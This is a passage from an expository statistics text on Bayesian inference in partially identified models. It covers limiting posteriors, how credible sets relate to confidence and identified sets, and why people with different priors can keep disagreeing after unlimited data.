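When the limiting posterior is wide, the analyst has a probability distribution over the identified set, whereas a non-Bayesian analysis would report only the set. Gustafson asked how informative the shape of that distribution is in *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models* (2010). He gave a fuller answer in a technical report, *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2011), and published a journal article with the same title as the report in 2014.

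In the HIV survey, the ends of the interval determine φ, so for a given prior each identified set has exactly one limiting posterior. The Bayesian answer therefore adds little to the non-Bayesian one beyond the prior. In other models, two values of φ can share an identified set but have different limiting posteriors. Because the data reveal φ, they also determine which of the two shapes the posterior takes.

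To measure what this is worth, Gustafson scores a density by its logarithm at the true value of the target, so a density that is high at the truth scores well. He draws many true parameter values from the prior and averages the scores. The Bayes risk is minus this average. He compares four densities, all with unlimited data:

- the full posterior, which conditions on φ;
- the set-only posterior, which uses the same prior but conditions only on the identified set;
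- the prior for the target, cut down to the identified set;
- the uniform density on the identified set.

The advantage of the full posterior over the uniform density then splits into two parts:

risk(uniform) − risk(full) = [risk(uniform) − risk(set-only)] + [risk(set-only) − risk(full)].

The first bracket is the value of using the set well, and the second is the value of information beyond the set. Neither can be negative, because the posterior has the lowest Bayes risk of any density based on the same information. The same split works if the cut-down prior replaces the uniform density.

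#### A trial with imperfect compliance

In Gustafson's first example, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a control group, but some people ignore the assignment. Never-takers refuse the treatment and always-takers obtain it, whatever their group, while compliers do as assigned. The outcome is either 0 or 1. The target is the average causal effect, which is the average outcome if everyone took the treatment minus the average outcome if no one did.

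With unlimited data, the trial reveals the share of each type and most of the average outcomes. Two averages remain unseen: U, the outcome of never-takers if they took the treatment, and V, the outcome of always-takers if they did not. If w_N and w_A are the shares of never-takers and always-takers, then

effect = a + w_N (U − ½) − w_A (V − ½),

where the data identify a. Since U and V can each be anything from 0 to 1, the identified set runs from a − (w_N + w_A)/2 to a + (w_N + w_A)/2. Its length depends only on the total share of noncompliers.

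Gustafson gives U and V independent uniform priors. The sum of two independent uniform variables with ranges of different widths has a trapezoidal density, with a flat top that extends |w_N − w_A|/2 on each side of a. The trapezoid becomes a triangle if the two shares are equal and a rectangle if one of them is zero.

Suppose 60% of people are compliers and a is 0.5. The identified set is then 0.3 to 0.7, regardless of how the other 40% divide between never-takers and always-takers. But the split does affect the probability that the effect is within 0.05 of the centre. This probability is 29% with 35% never-takers and 5% always-takers, and rises to 40% with 25% never-takers and 15% always-takers, because the uncertainties about U and V cancel more often when the two groups are closer in size.

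#### Genes, exposure and disease

The second example concerns a disease, an exposure such as smoking, and a genetic variant. The researchers know how common the disease is among people with and without the variant. They also know r, the share of the population that is exposed, but have no data linking exposure to disease in individuals. They assume that exposure is independent of the variant and that unexposed people have the same risk, μ₀, with or without it. Exposed people have risk μ₁₀ without the variant and μ₁₁ with it. The data identify the overall risk in each group:

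φ₀ = (1 − r)μ₀ + rμ₁₀ without the variant, and φ₁ = (1 − r)μ₀ + rμ₁₁ with it.

The target is μ₁₁ − μ₀, the effect of exposure on people with the variant. Gustafson gives the three risks independent priors with density 6x(1 − x), which mildly favours risks near 50%.

Suppose half the population is exposed and 20% of people with the variant have the disease. Then μ₀ + μ₁₁ = 0.4, so the effect is between −0.4 and 0.4. This identified set is the same for any disease rate between 20% and 50% among people without the variant. But the limiting posterior probability that exposure is harmful is 65% if that rate is 20%, and 35% if it is 50%.

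This happens because the prior gives more weight to moderate risks. When the rate without the variant is 20%, a lower μ₀ means both μ₁₀ and μ₁₁ are higher and so closer to 50%. When the rate is 50%, a higher μ₀ brings both μ₀ and μ₁₀ closer to 50%. If the three risks had uniform priors, the limiting posterior would be uniform in every case and both probabilities would be 50%.

#### The results

Gustafson computed the average scores in each example using 10,000 draws from the prior. The table shows the differences between these averages as how much higher one density typically is than another at the true value.

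| | Compliance trial | Gene-environment study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full posterior compared with set-only posterior | 2.4% higher | 0.3% higher |
| Set-only posterior compared with uniform density | 9% higher | 21% higher |
| Set-only posterior compared with cut-down prior | 15% higher | 17% higher |

In both examples, most of the gain comes from using the set well. The information beyond the set is detectable in the compliance trial and negligible in the gene-environment study, though it can matter in individual cases like the one above. In that case, if the disease rate without the variant were 35%, the probability that exposure is harmful would be exactly 50%, so the average over all rates hides gains at both extremes.

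In the compliance trial, truncating the prior for the effect to the identified set does worse than ignoring the prior. The prior peaks at zero, so the truncated version puts more weight on values nearer zero. But much of that peak came from uncertainty about quantities that are now known from the data, and the limiting posterior is symmetric around a, wherever a lies.

Commenting on *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes* by Richardson, Evans and Robins (2011), Gustafson called the data's influence on the posterior's shape in the compliance trial "fairly mild". He expected a stronger influence in models where φ is a complicated function of the original parameters, but he thought even a small gain challenged the common view that unlimited data can reveal only the identified set.

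That view needs a modest correction. The extra information is in φ, which a non-Bayesian can also report, for instance by stating the shares of never-takers and always-takers next to the bounds. Turning those shares into a trapezoid requires the prior on U and V.

### Averaging over the analyst's own prior

All of these gains are averages over true values drawn from the same prior that produced the posterior, so no alternative can do better than the posterior on average. Gustafson writes that if performance is averaged over a prior π, "we gain a lot by using π as a prior distribution" to build the estimator.

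Gustafson therefore tested what happens in the compliance trial when the analyst's prior on the shares of the three types stays uniform but the true shares come from a different distribution. He moved that distribution increasingly far from uniform, in the direction that changed the posterior's advantage over the uniform density fastest. The advantage survived even when most of the simulated populations had very few never-takers or very few always-takers, and he took this as a sign of considerable robustness.

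The test is weaker than it looks because it changed only the distribution of the shares, which the data identify anyway. U and V still came from independent uniform distributions, as the analyst assumed. The conditional prior was therefore correct in every simulation, and a correct conditional prior cannot do worse on average than the uniform density, whatever the distribution of φ.

A harder test would change how U and V are related. In the trial with 25% never-takers and 15% always-takers, U and V would each remain uniform between 0 and 1, and the analyst would still assume that they are independent.

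| True relation between U and V | Typical height of the analyst's posterior at the true effect, compared with the uniform density |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | 19% higher |
| Always equal | 60% higher |
| Always sum to 1 | 24% lower |

The trial data don't include U or V, so they provide no evidence about which row applies. If U and V sum to 1, the true effect is equally likely to be anywhere in the identified set, and the trapezoid puts too little probability near the ends.

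Richardson and colleagues show how sensitive a posterior can be to assumptions about unseen outcomes, using a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine with 337 patients. Their prior gave each of eight combinations of compliance and response a weight of 1. Raising one weight to 1.2 and lowering another to 0.8 considerably changed the posterior for the average effect. These two weights determine how many of the never-takers who do not improve without the drug would have been helped by it, and the change raises that expected share from 50% to 60%. These never-takers make up about 32% of the treatment group, so the expected effect rises by about 3 percentage points.

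Richardson and colleagues prefer to report a posterior for the bounds, or to plot the effect against the unidentified quantity, because useful prior information about that quantity may be hard to find. More recently, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* also put the posterior on the identified set instead of on a point within it. Putting it on the set gives up the gains in Gustafson's table, which are real if the analyst has good reasons for the conditional prior. In the compliance trial, the analyst would need to know something about how never-takers respond to the treatment, perhaps from another study in which they had to take it.

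## Credible sets compared with identified sets and confidence sets

In a large sample, a 90% credible set for a partially identified parameter usually lies inside the estimated identified set, while a 90% confidence set extends beyond it.

### Why the two sets agree in ordinary models

A Bayesian and a frequentist would both report a 90% interval of about 5.2% to 8.1% for p₁₁, the point-identified probability of an observed positive result in the HIV survey.

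The Bayesian and the frequentist derive the same interval differently. Near its peak, the log likelihood is close to a parabola that gets steeper as the sample grows. Only parameter values within a few standard errors of the estimate fit the data well, and a smooth prior is almost constant over such a short range. The posterior is therefore approximately normal and centred on the estimate. The frequentist holds the parameter fixed and considers repeated samples, in which the estimate is approximately normal and centred on the true value. Both distributions have the same standard deviation, so both intervals extend 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate.

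This symmetry fails under partial identification because the posterior of θ spreads across the whole identified set, no matter how precise the estimate of φ is.

### The interval model

The difference is easiest to see in Moon and Schorfheide's model with normal observations, where the prior for θ given φ is uniform between φ and φ + λ. The table shows the 90% sets when λ = 1 and φ̂ = 0.

| Observations | Credible set | Estimated identified set | Confidence set |
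| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | [−0.38, 1.38] | [0, 1] | [−0.57, 1.57] |
| 500 | [0.05, 0.95] | [0, 1] | [−0.057, 1.057] |
| Unlimited | [0.05, 0.95] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

With five observations, most of the uncertainty is about φ, and both sets extend well beyond the estimated identified set. With 500, the posterior is nearly uniform between 0 and 1, so a 90% credible set leaves out 5% of the probability at each end.

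A 90% confidence interval has to cover every possible θ in at least 90% of samples, including θ = φ, the lower end of the identified set. The estimated identified set starts at φ̂, which is above φ in half of all samples, so it misses this θ half the time. Starting the interval 1.28 standard errors lower raises the coverage to 90%. The multiplier is 1.28 rather than 1.645 because the upper end of the interval is so far away that the interval can miss this θ only by starting above it.

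The 2012 version of Moon and Schorfheide's paper proves this nesting for a general class of models. It concerns the highest-posterior-density set, which collects the values with the highest density until they hold 90% of the posterior probability. Under the conditions for the limiting posterior, and if the confidence set contains the estimated identified set, Moon and Schorfheide show two things about large samples:

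- The part of the credible set outside the confidence set has a posterior probability that goes to zero.
- The part of the confidence set outside the credible set has a posterior probability of at least 10% in the limit.

In large samples, the posterior probability of the estimated identified set is close to 1. The confidence set contains the estimated identified set, so its posterior probability is also close to 1. The credible set holds only 90% of the posterior probability, so nearly all of the other 10% lies in the part of the confidence set outside the credible set. Liao and Simoni obtain a similar result without a full parametric likelihood.

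The theorem does not determine which part of the identified set the credible set leaves out. In the interval model, the limiting density is flat, so any subset with 90% of the length would be an equally good credible set. The central interval is preferable in finite samples only because the posterior density falls slightly towards the ends. If the conditional prior put most of its weight near the ends, the credible set would leave out the middle.

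### Where the credible set covers the truth

Molinari calls such credible sets "too narrow from the frequentist perspective". How serious this is depends on where the true θ lies. The next table gives the share of repeated samples in which each 90% set contains it.

| | θ at the lower end of the identified set | θ 0.05 above the lower end | θ 0.10 above the lower end | θ in the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
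| Credible set, 5 observations | 80% | 83% | 85% | 95% |
| Credible set, 500 observations | 15% | 53% | 88% | 100% |
| Credible set, 10,000 observations | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Confidence set, 500 observations | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

As the sample grows, the credible set covers true values near the ends of the identified set less often. In the limit, it always covers the central values and never covers those within 0.05 of an end. But its average coverage, with true values spread uniformly across the identified set, is exactly 90% at every sample size.

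Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, explains the coverage of credible sets averaged over the prior. If the true parameters are drawn from the analyst's prior and the data are generated from those parameters, a 90% credible set contains the truth with probability 90%, whatever the sample size and whether or not the model is identified. But with unlimited data, the set either contains a given true value or doesn't, so coverage at that value is 0% or 100%. The values with zero coverage must therefore have a total prior probability of 10%.

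Gustafson proves that the 90% credible set is no more likely to fail when the data are surprising under the prior. Given any value of any identified quantity, the conditional prior probability that the set misses the true value is still 10%. This is because unlimited data determine the identified quantity, so an analyst who had known it from the start would have reached the same credible set. The 90% average, like the posterior's advantage over the uniform density, therefore requires only the conditional prior to be correct.

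Where the failures occur is harder to predict. Suppose that in the compliance trial the unseen averages are U = 0.9 for never-takers and V = 0.1 for always-takers. If the two groups are equally common, the limiting 95% credible set for the average effect misses the truth, because it fails whenever U and V differ by more than 0.78. If there are no always-takers, the set covers the truth, because it fails only when U is below 0.025 or above 0.975. With U = 0.98 and V = 0.5, the set covers the truth when the groups are equally common and misses it when there are no always-takers.

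Many of the failures in Gustafson's simulation occurred at ordinary values of the average effect, so an analyst can't rule out a failure just because the estimated effect looks plausible.

Gustafson also looked at finite samples, using an imperfect test on which 25% of people test positive. The analyst knows only that the sensitivity is at least 70% and the specificity at least 90%, which puts prevalence between 16.7% and 35.7%. He computed the coverage of the 90% credible interval for five combinations of sensitivity and specificity. As the sample grew, coverage tended to 100% for the three with prevalence between 28.6% and 31.4%, and to zero for the two with prevalence of 32.9% and 34.3%. Coverage fell to zero slowly, so a simulation with a moderate sample could make the interval look better than it is.

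### Two exceptions

If the identified set is very short compared with the standard error, the credible set and the confidence set coincide again. In the earlier case with λ = 0.01 and 100 observations, both run from −0.16 to 0.17 if the estimate is 0. The confidence set needs almost 1.645 standard errors on each side because it can miss the true value on either. Keeping the multiplier at 1.28 would reduce coverage to about 80%, so the multiplier has to depend on the length of the identified set.

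Credible and confidence sets can also coincide when the target is the whole parameter vector. Suppose the target in the interval model is the pair (θ, θ − φ). This pair determines φ, and the pairs compatible with a given φ form a line segment in the plane. The posterior gives any single segment probability zero, so a credible set must include segments for neighbouring values of φ. Moon and Schorfheide compare sets that combine a range of φ with a share of each segment. The smallest 90% credible set of this kind contains the full segment for every φ within 1.645 standard errors of its estimate, and this is also the 90% confidence set.

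This coincidence depends on the uniform conditional prior. In the earlier example, a and b had normal priors and the data identified only their sum. The 90% confidence set for the pair is a thin, infinitely long strip around the line a + b = 3. The smallest 90% credible set is a narrow ellipse centred near a = b = 1.5. The point a = 10, b = −7 fits the data perfectly and lies in the strip, but it is outside the ellipse.

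### An entry game between two firms

Partial identification often arises in economists' models of market entry. In Moon and Schorfheide's version, two firms decide whether to enter each of many markets. Firm i earns βᵢ plus a random term if it enters alone, and γᵢ less if the other firm enters too. The firms know the random terms, but the analyst doesn't. When each firm could make a profit alone but neither could if both entered, the theory predicts that one firm enters but not which one.

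Let q be the probability that firm 1 is the one that enters in such a market. The model has five unknowns: the two βs, the two γs and q. The data supply only three independent proportions: how often neither firm enters, how often both enter, and how often firm 1 enters alone.

Moon and Schorfheide simulated samples of 50 and 1,000 markets with β₁ = 0.7, β₂ = 0.5, both γs equal to 1 and q = 0.7. With these values, about 14% of markets could go to either firm. They gave the βs and γs very wide priors and tried three priors on q, with means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

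The prior on q would matter even if the analyst knew the true entry rates exactly and also knew that γ₁ = γ₂. Those entry rates imply β₁ = 0.83 and β₂ = 0.34 if q is 0.2, but β₁ = 0.67 and β₂ = 0.53 if q is 0.8. Firm 1 enters alone more often than firm 2, and the prior on q affects how much of that difference the analyst attributes to firm 1's higher profits and how much to its selection in contested markets.

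With 50 markets, the posteriors for the entry rates were nearly the same under all three priors. The posteriors for the profit parameters shifted somewhat, but uncertainty about the entry rates mattered more. With 1,000 markets, the posterior for β₁ and γ₁ concentrated near the estimated identified set. Uncertainty about the entry rates shrinks as the sample grows, but the shift due to the prior on q remains, so that shift accounts for more of the result in a large sample.

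In the 2012 version, Moon and Schorfheide recommend that analysts report an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. In the entry game, that would let a reader see that the split between profits and selection depends partly on the prior for q.

### Covering the true value or the whole identified set

A frequentist confidence set can be designed to cover the true θ or to cover the entire identified set. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that covering the entire set tends to require a longer interval. In the interval model with 500 observations, the 90% confidence set for θ covers the whole identified set in only 80% of samples, because a large error in φ̂ in either direction leaves one end of the set uncovered. Covering the whole set in 90% of samples requires 1.645 standard errors on each side.

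| Interval with 500 observations | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| [0.05, 0.95], credible set for θ | Locating θ with 90% probability, given the data and the conditional prior |
| [0, 1], estimated identified set | Listing the values of θ that would fit if φ equalled its estimate |
| [−0.057, 1.057], confidence set for θ | Covering the true θ in at least 90% of samples, wherever it lies |
| [−0.074, 1.074], confidence set for the identified set | Covering every value compatible with the true φ, all together, in 90% of samples |

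Moon and Schorfheide found the literature unclear about when a researcher should prefer to cover the whole identified set. They offer what they call a loose argument that some readers may want to guard against the worst case and so need a range that includes every value in it. A Bayesian making a decision can minimise expected loss under the posterior of θ and needs no set. But this decision depends on the conditional prior, so readers with different conditional priors may need different decisions from the same data, and an interval for the identified set is more useful to them.

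### Posterior probabilities for the identified set

A Bayesian can also make inferences about the identified set itself. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, start from a posterior for φ alone, without specifying a prior for θ. Each value of φ implies an identified set, so the posterior for φ gives a posterior for the set. The analyst draws φ from its posterior many times, computes the identified set for each draw, and counts how many of the sets have a given property.

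For the HIV survey, a flat prior on the three identified probabilities gives these results.

| Question about prevalence | Posterior probability of yes |
| --- | --- |
| Is 10% compatible with φ? | 89% |
| Are all the values compatible with φ above 6%? | 78% |
| Is at least one value compatible with φ above 6%? | Almost 100% |

The 89% is the probability that 10% belongs to the identified set, not the probability that prevalence is 10%. Many other values also have a high probability of belonging to the set. Kline and Tamer show that, as the sample grows, the probability of a true statement about the identified set goes to 1 and that of a false one goes to 0, apart from borderline cases. The prior on φ then stops mattering, as in any ordinary model, because the identified set is point identified. The probabilities of statements about the identified set also bound the posterior probabilities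 that different conditional priors could produce for θ.

Kline and Tamer define a credible set for the identified set as one that contains the whole identified set with a stated posterior probability. Bayesian and frequentist inference agree again when both target the identified set. In the interval model, [−0.074, 1.074] contains the identified set with 90% posterior probability, and the same procedure covers the identified set in 90% of repeated samples.

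This agreement extends to many intervals whose ends are smooth functions of φ, but it can fail where an end has a kink. Suppose the lower end is the larger of two unknown means that happen to be equal, and the analyst estimates them independently with flat priors. A lower limit that has a 90% posterior probability of being below the true lower end is actually below it in only 67% of samples. The larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the posterior doesn't correct for this. Kline and Tamer also warn that their result holds at each fixed φ but not uniformly, so coverage can be poor in small samples when φ is merely close to a kink.

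They also propose a set for θ itself, containing every value with at least a 10% posterior probability of belonging to the identified set. In the interval model this set is [−0.057, 1.057], the same as the frequentist confidence set for θ. The set may be empty when θ is point identified, because no single value then has a positive probability of being the right one.

Liao and Simoni construct credible sets for the identified set using its support function, which records how far a convex set extends in each direction. For an interval, this amounts to recording its two ends. Their credible sets are also valid confidence sets under suitable conditions. In another method, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, finds the level of fit that 90% of the draws reach, and keeps every parameter value that fits at least that well. All values in the identified set fit equally well, so their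 relative prior probabilities do not affect the cutoff in large samples. This method can also remain valid when the identified set shrinks to a point.

Florens and Simoni put a flexible prior on the distribution of the data and report prior and posterior probabilities for the identified set. Their analysis is fully Bayesian and does not try to match frequentist coverage. This is internally consistent, but a reader who wants to know how often the procedure would fail has to work that out separately.

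### Projection and its cost

The simplest construction, which Moon and Schorfheide suggested in 2009, starts with an ordinary 90% set for φ and takes every θ compatible with at least one φ in that set. If the set for φ contains the true φ, the resulting set for θ contains the whole identified set, so its coverage and its posterior probability are both at least 90%. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) applies this construction to models of people who make repeated choices and consider the future when choosing, starting from a credible set for the choice probabilities. It recommends reporting the resulting set, even though the set may be wider than necessary, because in the limit the set doesn't depend on the shape of the prior.

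Gafarov, Meier and Montiel Olea (2025), in *Projection Inference for Set-Identified SVARs*, study projection for structural vector autoregressions, which explain several economic series by their past values and by unobserved shocks, such as shifts in supply and demand. Analysts often assume only the direction of each shock's immediate effects, which leaves the size of those effects partially identified. Gafarov and colleagues prove that projection regions have at least the stated coverage uniformly over a large class of models, and that in large samples their posterior probability is also at least that level for any conditional prior. The proof does not require the ends of the identified set to be smooth, so they can have kinks.

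Projection makes the region wider, severely so in some cases where φ has many components. Gafarov and colleagues give the example of a model of US wages and employment with six lags of each, where φ has 27 components. If the bounds are smooth, a 90% projection region for a single effect extends about 6 standard errors beyond each estimated bound, whereas 1.645 would be enough in the interval model. Part of the extra width allows the region to cover the effects of every shock on every series at all horizons together. Gafarov and colleagues remove the excess by shrinking the region until it contains the identified sets for exactly the desired share of posterior draws of φ.

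They estimated the model on quarterly data from 1970 to 2014. The effect of a demand shock on employment after five years was at most 2% under one published prior but could be as large as 4% under another. The upper end of the projection region was about 2.5%. In large samples, the projection region should hold nearly all of the posterior probability, so it is surprising that a credible set extends so far beyond it. This is probably because 44 years of quarterly data were not enough to remove the second prior's influence on φ itself.

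The original projection region did not determine the effect of a supply shock on wages over the five years. After calibration, the region showed that an expansionary supply shock lowers wages in every quarter, but the sign of its later effect on employment remained undetermined.

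## Where people with different priors agree and where they never do

A common defence of subjective priors is that all "rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data" (Parmigiani, 2012, *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*). This is true of predictions of future data, but it can fail for parameters.

### What merges

The result behind the claim comes from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Two people hold probability distributions P and Q over an endless sequence of observations. They may disagree about how probable any event is, but they must agree on which events have positive probability. This condition is called mutual absolute continuity. Let

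dₙ = the largest value of |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)|,

where E can be any event about the observations after the nth. The theorem states that both people are certain that dₙ will go to zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source economics project, proves this by following the ratio Q(x₁, …, xₙ)/P(x₁, …, xₙ), which compares how well the two people predicted the data so far. Under the condition, the ratio converges to a positive, finite number. Once it is close to that limit, new data barely change it, so the two people must be giving those data almost the same probabilities.

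In the lecture's main example, one person expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and the other expects 89%. The coin's true rate of heads is 65%. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differ by about 1 percentage point. The distance dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because it also covers events about the long run, such as whether the share of heads will end up above 64%.

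According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), this kind of merging essentially requires absolute continuity. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky work out a weaker condition under which predictions of the near future can merge.

The theorem covers only events defined by observations. A long sequence of observations reveals φ, so beliefs about φ merge too. But the prior on θ affects predictions only through the prior on φ. The theorem's condition therefore doesn't restrict the conditional prior of θ given φ, and the merging it guarantees doesn't bring different conditional priors any closer.

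### Agreement about data, disagreement about a

In the earlier example, the observations had mean a + b and variance 1. Suppose one analyst gives a and b prior variances of 1 each, and another gives them variances of 1 and 4. The sample mean is 3.

| Observations | Probability that a exceeds 1 (first analyst, second analyst) | Probability that the next observation exceeds 3 (first analyst, second analyst) |
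| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16%, 16% | 4%, 11% |
| 1 | 50%, 29% | 22%, 36% |
| 10 | 72%, 32% | 45%, 48% |
| Unlimited | 76%, 33% | 50%, 50% |

The two analysts began with identical beliefs about a, and the same data led them to disagree. They had differed from the start about how to divide a given sum between a and b, but this did not affect their beliefs about a until they learned the sum. Their predictions of new observations started out different and became identical.

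No further data of the same kind can show that either analyst is wrong about a. The second analyst predicted the whole sequence slightly better, by a factor of about 2.4, because a sum of 3 was less surprising under the wider prior, but this has nothing to do with how the sum is split. A third analyst with prior variances of 4 and 1 would make exactly the same predictions as the second at every sample size, yet end up 94% sure that a exceeds 1.

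Betting wouldn't settle the analysts' disagreement about a either. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, read in Bayesian terms, concerns only what a Bayesian believes will happen. The paper proves a betting version, in which a gambler has a strategy that discredits at least one of two forecasters unless their forecasts converge. The analysts' forecasts do converge, so the gambler has nothing to exploit. The analysts could bet on a itself, but these observations would never determine who had won.

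Talking would not bring the two analysts to agreement either. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) sets out Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that people who share a prior and differ only in their information cannot "agree to disagree". If their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The theorem does not apply to the two analysts because they have the same information and different priors. Each can hear the other's probability and have no reason to change their own.

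### Slight doubt about how to read the evidence

The model with a and b is plainly unidentified. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that lasting disagreement can also arise in models that are very close to identified.

Two people want to know whether the state of the world is A or B, and they see the same endless series of yes-or-no signals. In the standard model, they know how accurate the signals are. If 75% of signals are "yes" in state A and 25% are in state B, the long-run share of "yes" reveals the state. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let each person be unsure of the share in each state, with densities f_A and f_B that are positive everywhere between 0 and 1. The structural parameter is now the state together with the share of "yes" it produces, and the data reveal only that share, φ. If π_A and π_B are a person's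 prior probabilities for the two states, the probability of A converges to

π_A f_A(φ) / [π_A f_A(φ) + π_B f_B(φ)].

This is the conditional prior of the state given φ, so two people will normally still disagree after seeing every signal.

A little doubt about the signals can cause more than a little disagreement, and a version of their main example with specific numbers shows why. The first person is 99% sure that the signals' accuracy is within a quarter of a percentage point of 75%, and the second is 99% sure that it is within a quarter of a percentage point of 76%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all possible accuracies. Their prior probabilities for state A are 1/3 and 2/3.

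| Long-run share of "yes" | First person's probability of A | Second person's probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 33% | almost 0% |
| 25% | almost 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | almost 100% | 67% |
| 76% | 33% | almost 100% |

If the share is 75%, the first person sees exactly what they expect in state A. The second finds 75% almost as unexpected in state A as in state B, so concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to the prior. Each person is about 99% sure of learning the state and equally sure that the other won't. The gap between their beliefs is at least a third whatever the share is. It stays that large even if the 1% of doubt, the width of the ranges and the distance between 75% and 76% all shrink towards zero together.

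Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some vanishingly small doubt about the signals has this effect in every standard model, even one in which both people expect the same accuracy. Such doubt can also change what people do. Suppose an asset pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B. Its owner gives A a probability of 1/3, while a buyer who can name the price gives it 2/3. In the standard model, the buyer purchases at once for 1/3 and expects to gain 1/3. With slight doubt about the signals, the buyer expects to learn the state while the owner's probability for A stays at 1/3. Waiting and buying only if the state is A is then worth 2/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/9, so the buyer waits.

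#### When agreement returns

The example depends on beliefs with sharp edges, where one percentage point separates near-certainty from no information. If the likelihood ratios between states vary more smoothly, the outcome depends on how fast each person's probability density falls for accuracies far from the expected one.

Suppose the first person expects an accuracy of 80% and the second expects 60%, both start with even odds, and 80% of the signals are "yes". The second person expects a "yes" share of 60% in state A and 40% in state B, so the observed share is 20 points from the first and 40 points from the second. If the second person's doubt about the accuracy is normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, the odds on A are about 400 to 1, and the two people practically agree. If the density of that doubt instead falls with the square of the distance, the odds are only 4 to 1. The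 second person's probability for A then stays at 80% while the first person is almost certain of A. Shrinking the scale of the doubt doesn't change these odds, because the ratio of the distances stays the same.

Agreement returns if the doubt has exponentially thin tails, but not if it has polynomial tails. Polynomial tails can arise from something as ordinary as a normal distribution with an unknown variance. But the disagreement they cause can be small. If the two people had expected 75% and 70% of the signals to be "yes", and 75% were, they would end up only about 1 percentage point apart.

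Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close for any given length of time before they separate. In the example with 75% and 76%, a few thousand signals would make both people nearly certain of A. If exactly 75% of signals were "yes", it would take about 50,000 to bring the second person's probability back down to 80%, so for many practical purposes the two would have agreed.

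A third route to agreement is for both people to believe that no share of "yes" signals is possible in both state A and state B. If they also agree on which shares are possible in each state, they are certain to agree in the end. Acemoglu and colleagues find this assumption unappealing. For example, someone certain that the accuracy is 75% who sees 60% "yes" in a million signals becomes sure of state A, attributes the discrepancy to chance and goes on predicting 75%.

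Checking the signals against cases where the state is known would be a more reliable remedy, because it would measure their accuracy directly, which no number of signals about the unknown state can do.

### Four ways a prior can outlast the data

The lasting disagreements above arise because the data do not identify a direction in the parameter space. A prior's influence can also persist for other reasons, which have different remedies.

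| Why the prior persists | More of the same data | A new kind of data | A different prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prior gives the truth zero probability | No help | No help | Cures it |
| The data leave a direction unidentified | No help | Cures it, if the new data depend on that direction | Changes the answer, but the data can't show whether for the better |
| The model is infinite-dimensional and the prior is inconsistent | No help | No guarantee | Can cure it |
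| Identification is weak | Cures it slowly | Cures it faster | Helps until the data take over |

#### Zero probability on the truth

If a prior gives a value zero probability, no data can raise that probability. In a QuantEcon exercise, one person is certain that a coin lands heads less than half the time, and another considers every rate possible. If the true rate is 70%, the first person's posterior piles up just below 50%, and dₙ goes to 1 instead of 0. This error is at least visible, because the first person keeps predicting about 50% heads and seeing about 70%.

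Zero probabilities in the conditional prior give no such warning. If the data show that a and b sum to 3, someone certain that a is twice b will conclude that a is exactly 2, while someone certain that b is twice a will conclude that a is exactly 1. Both will predict new observations well.

#### Inconsistency with infinitely many parameters

When data have finitely many possible outcomes, such as rolls of a die, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true probabilities if the prior doesn't exclude them. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives bounds that hold for every possible sequence of rolls, provided the prior puts enough weight on all reasonable regions. The posterior also concentrates on the truth in smooth models with finitely many identified parameters if the prior gives every neighbourhood of the truth positive probability.

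This stops being enough when the number of parameters is infinite. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe a model in which each observation equals an unknown centre plus an error. The error distribution is unknown except that it is symmetric around zero. Symmetry makes the centre point identified, and the sample mean or median would find it. The analyst gives the centre a normal prior and the error distribution a Dirichlet prior, which is a standard choice for unknown distributions. This Dirichlet prior is built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

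With continuous data, the resulting estimate can behave as if the errors were Cauchy. Suppose the true centre is 0 and most errors cluster tightly around +2 and −2. A Cauchy model fits such data best when its centre is near one cluster and the points in the other are outliers. As the sample grows, the estimate moves back and forth between about +1.7 and −1.7 and never settles at 0.

Joseph Doob had earlier proved that the posterior converges to the truth except on a set of values with prior probability zero. An analyst who trusts the prior is therefore certain that the posterior will converge to the truth. Diaconis and Freedman accept this for someone with a sharply defined prior, but object that most people choose a prior partly for mathematical convenience, and that in high-dimensional problems its arbitrary details can "swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

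They also prove that, for an identified model with suitable continuity, a prior is consistent if and only if every other Bayesian is sure that their own predictions will merge with those from that prior, in a weaker sense than Blackwell and Dubins's. An inconsistent prior can therefore cause lasting disagreement about future data, whereas an unidentified direction alone cannot.

A different prior can fix this, though a flat one may make it worse. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a regression on an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics, with a prior that mixes models using only the first characteristic, the first two, the first three, and so on. The estimates are consistent for every true regression function if the priors within each model are standard normal, but with flat priors "inconsistency is the rule".

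Diaconis and Freedman suggest finding such problems in advance by inventing data sets, computing the posterior for each and checking whether it looks reasonable. The same exercise reveals an unidentified direction if the analyst generates the data from known parameter values, because the posterior will not concentrate around those values as the data set grows.

#### Weak identification

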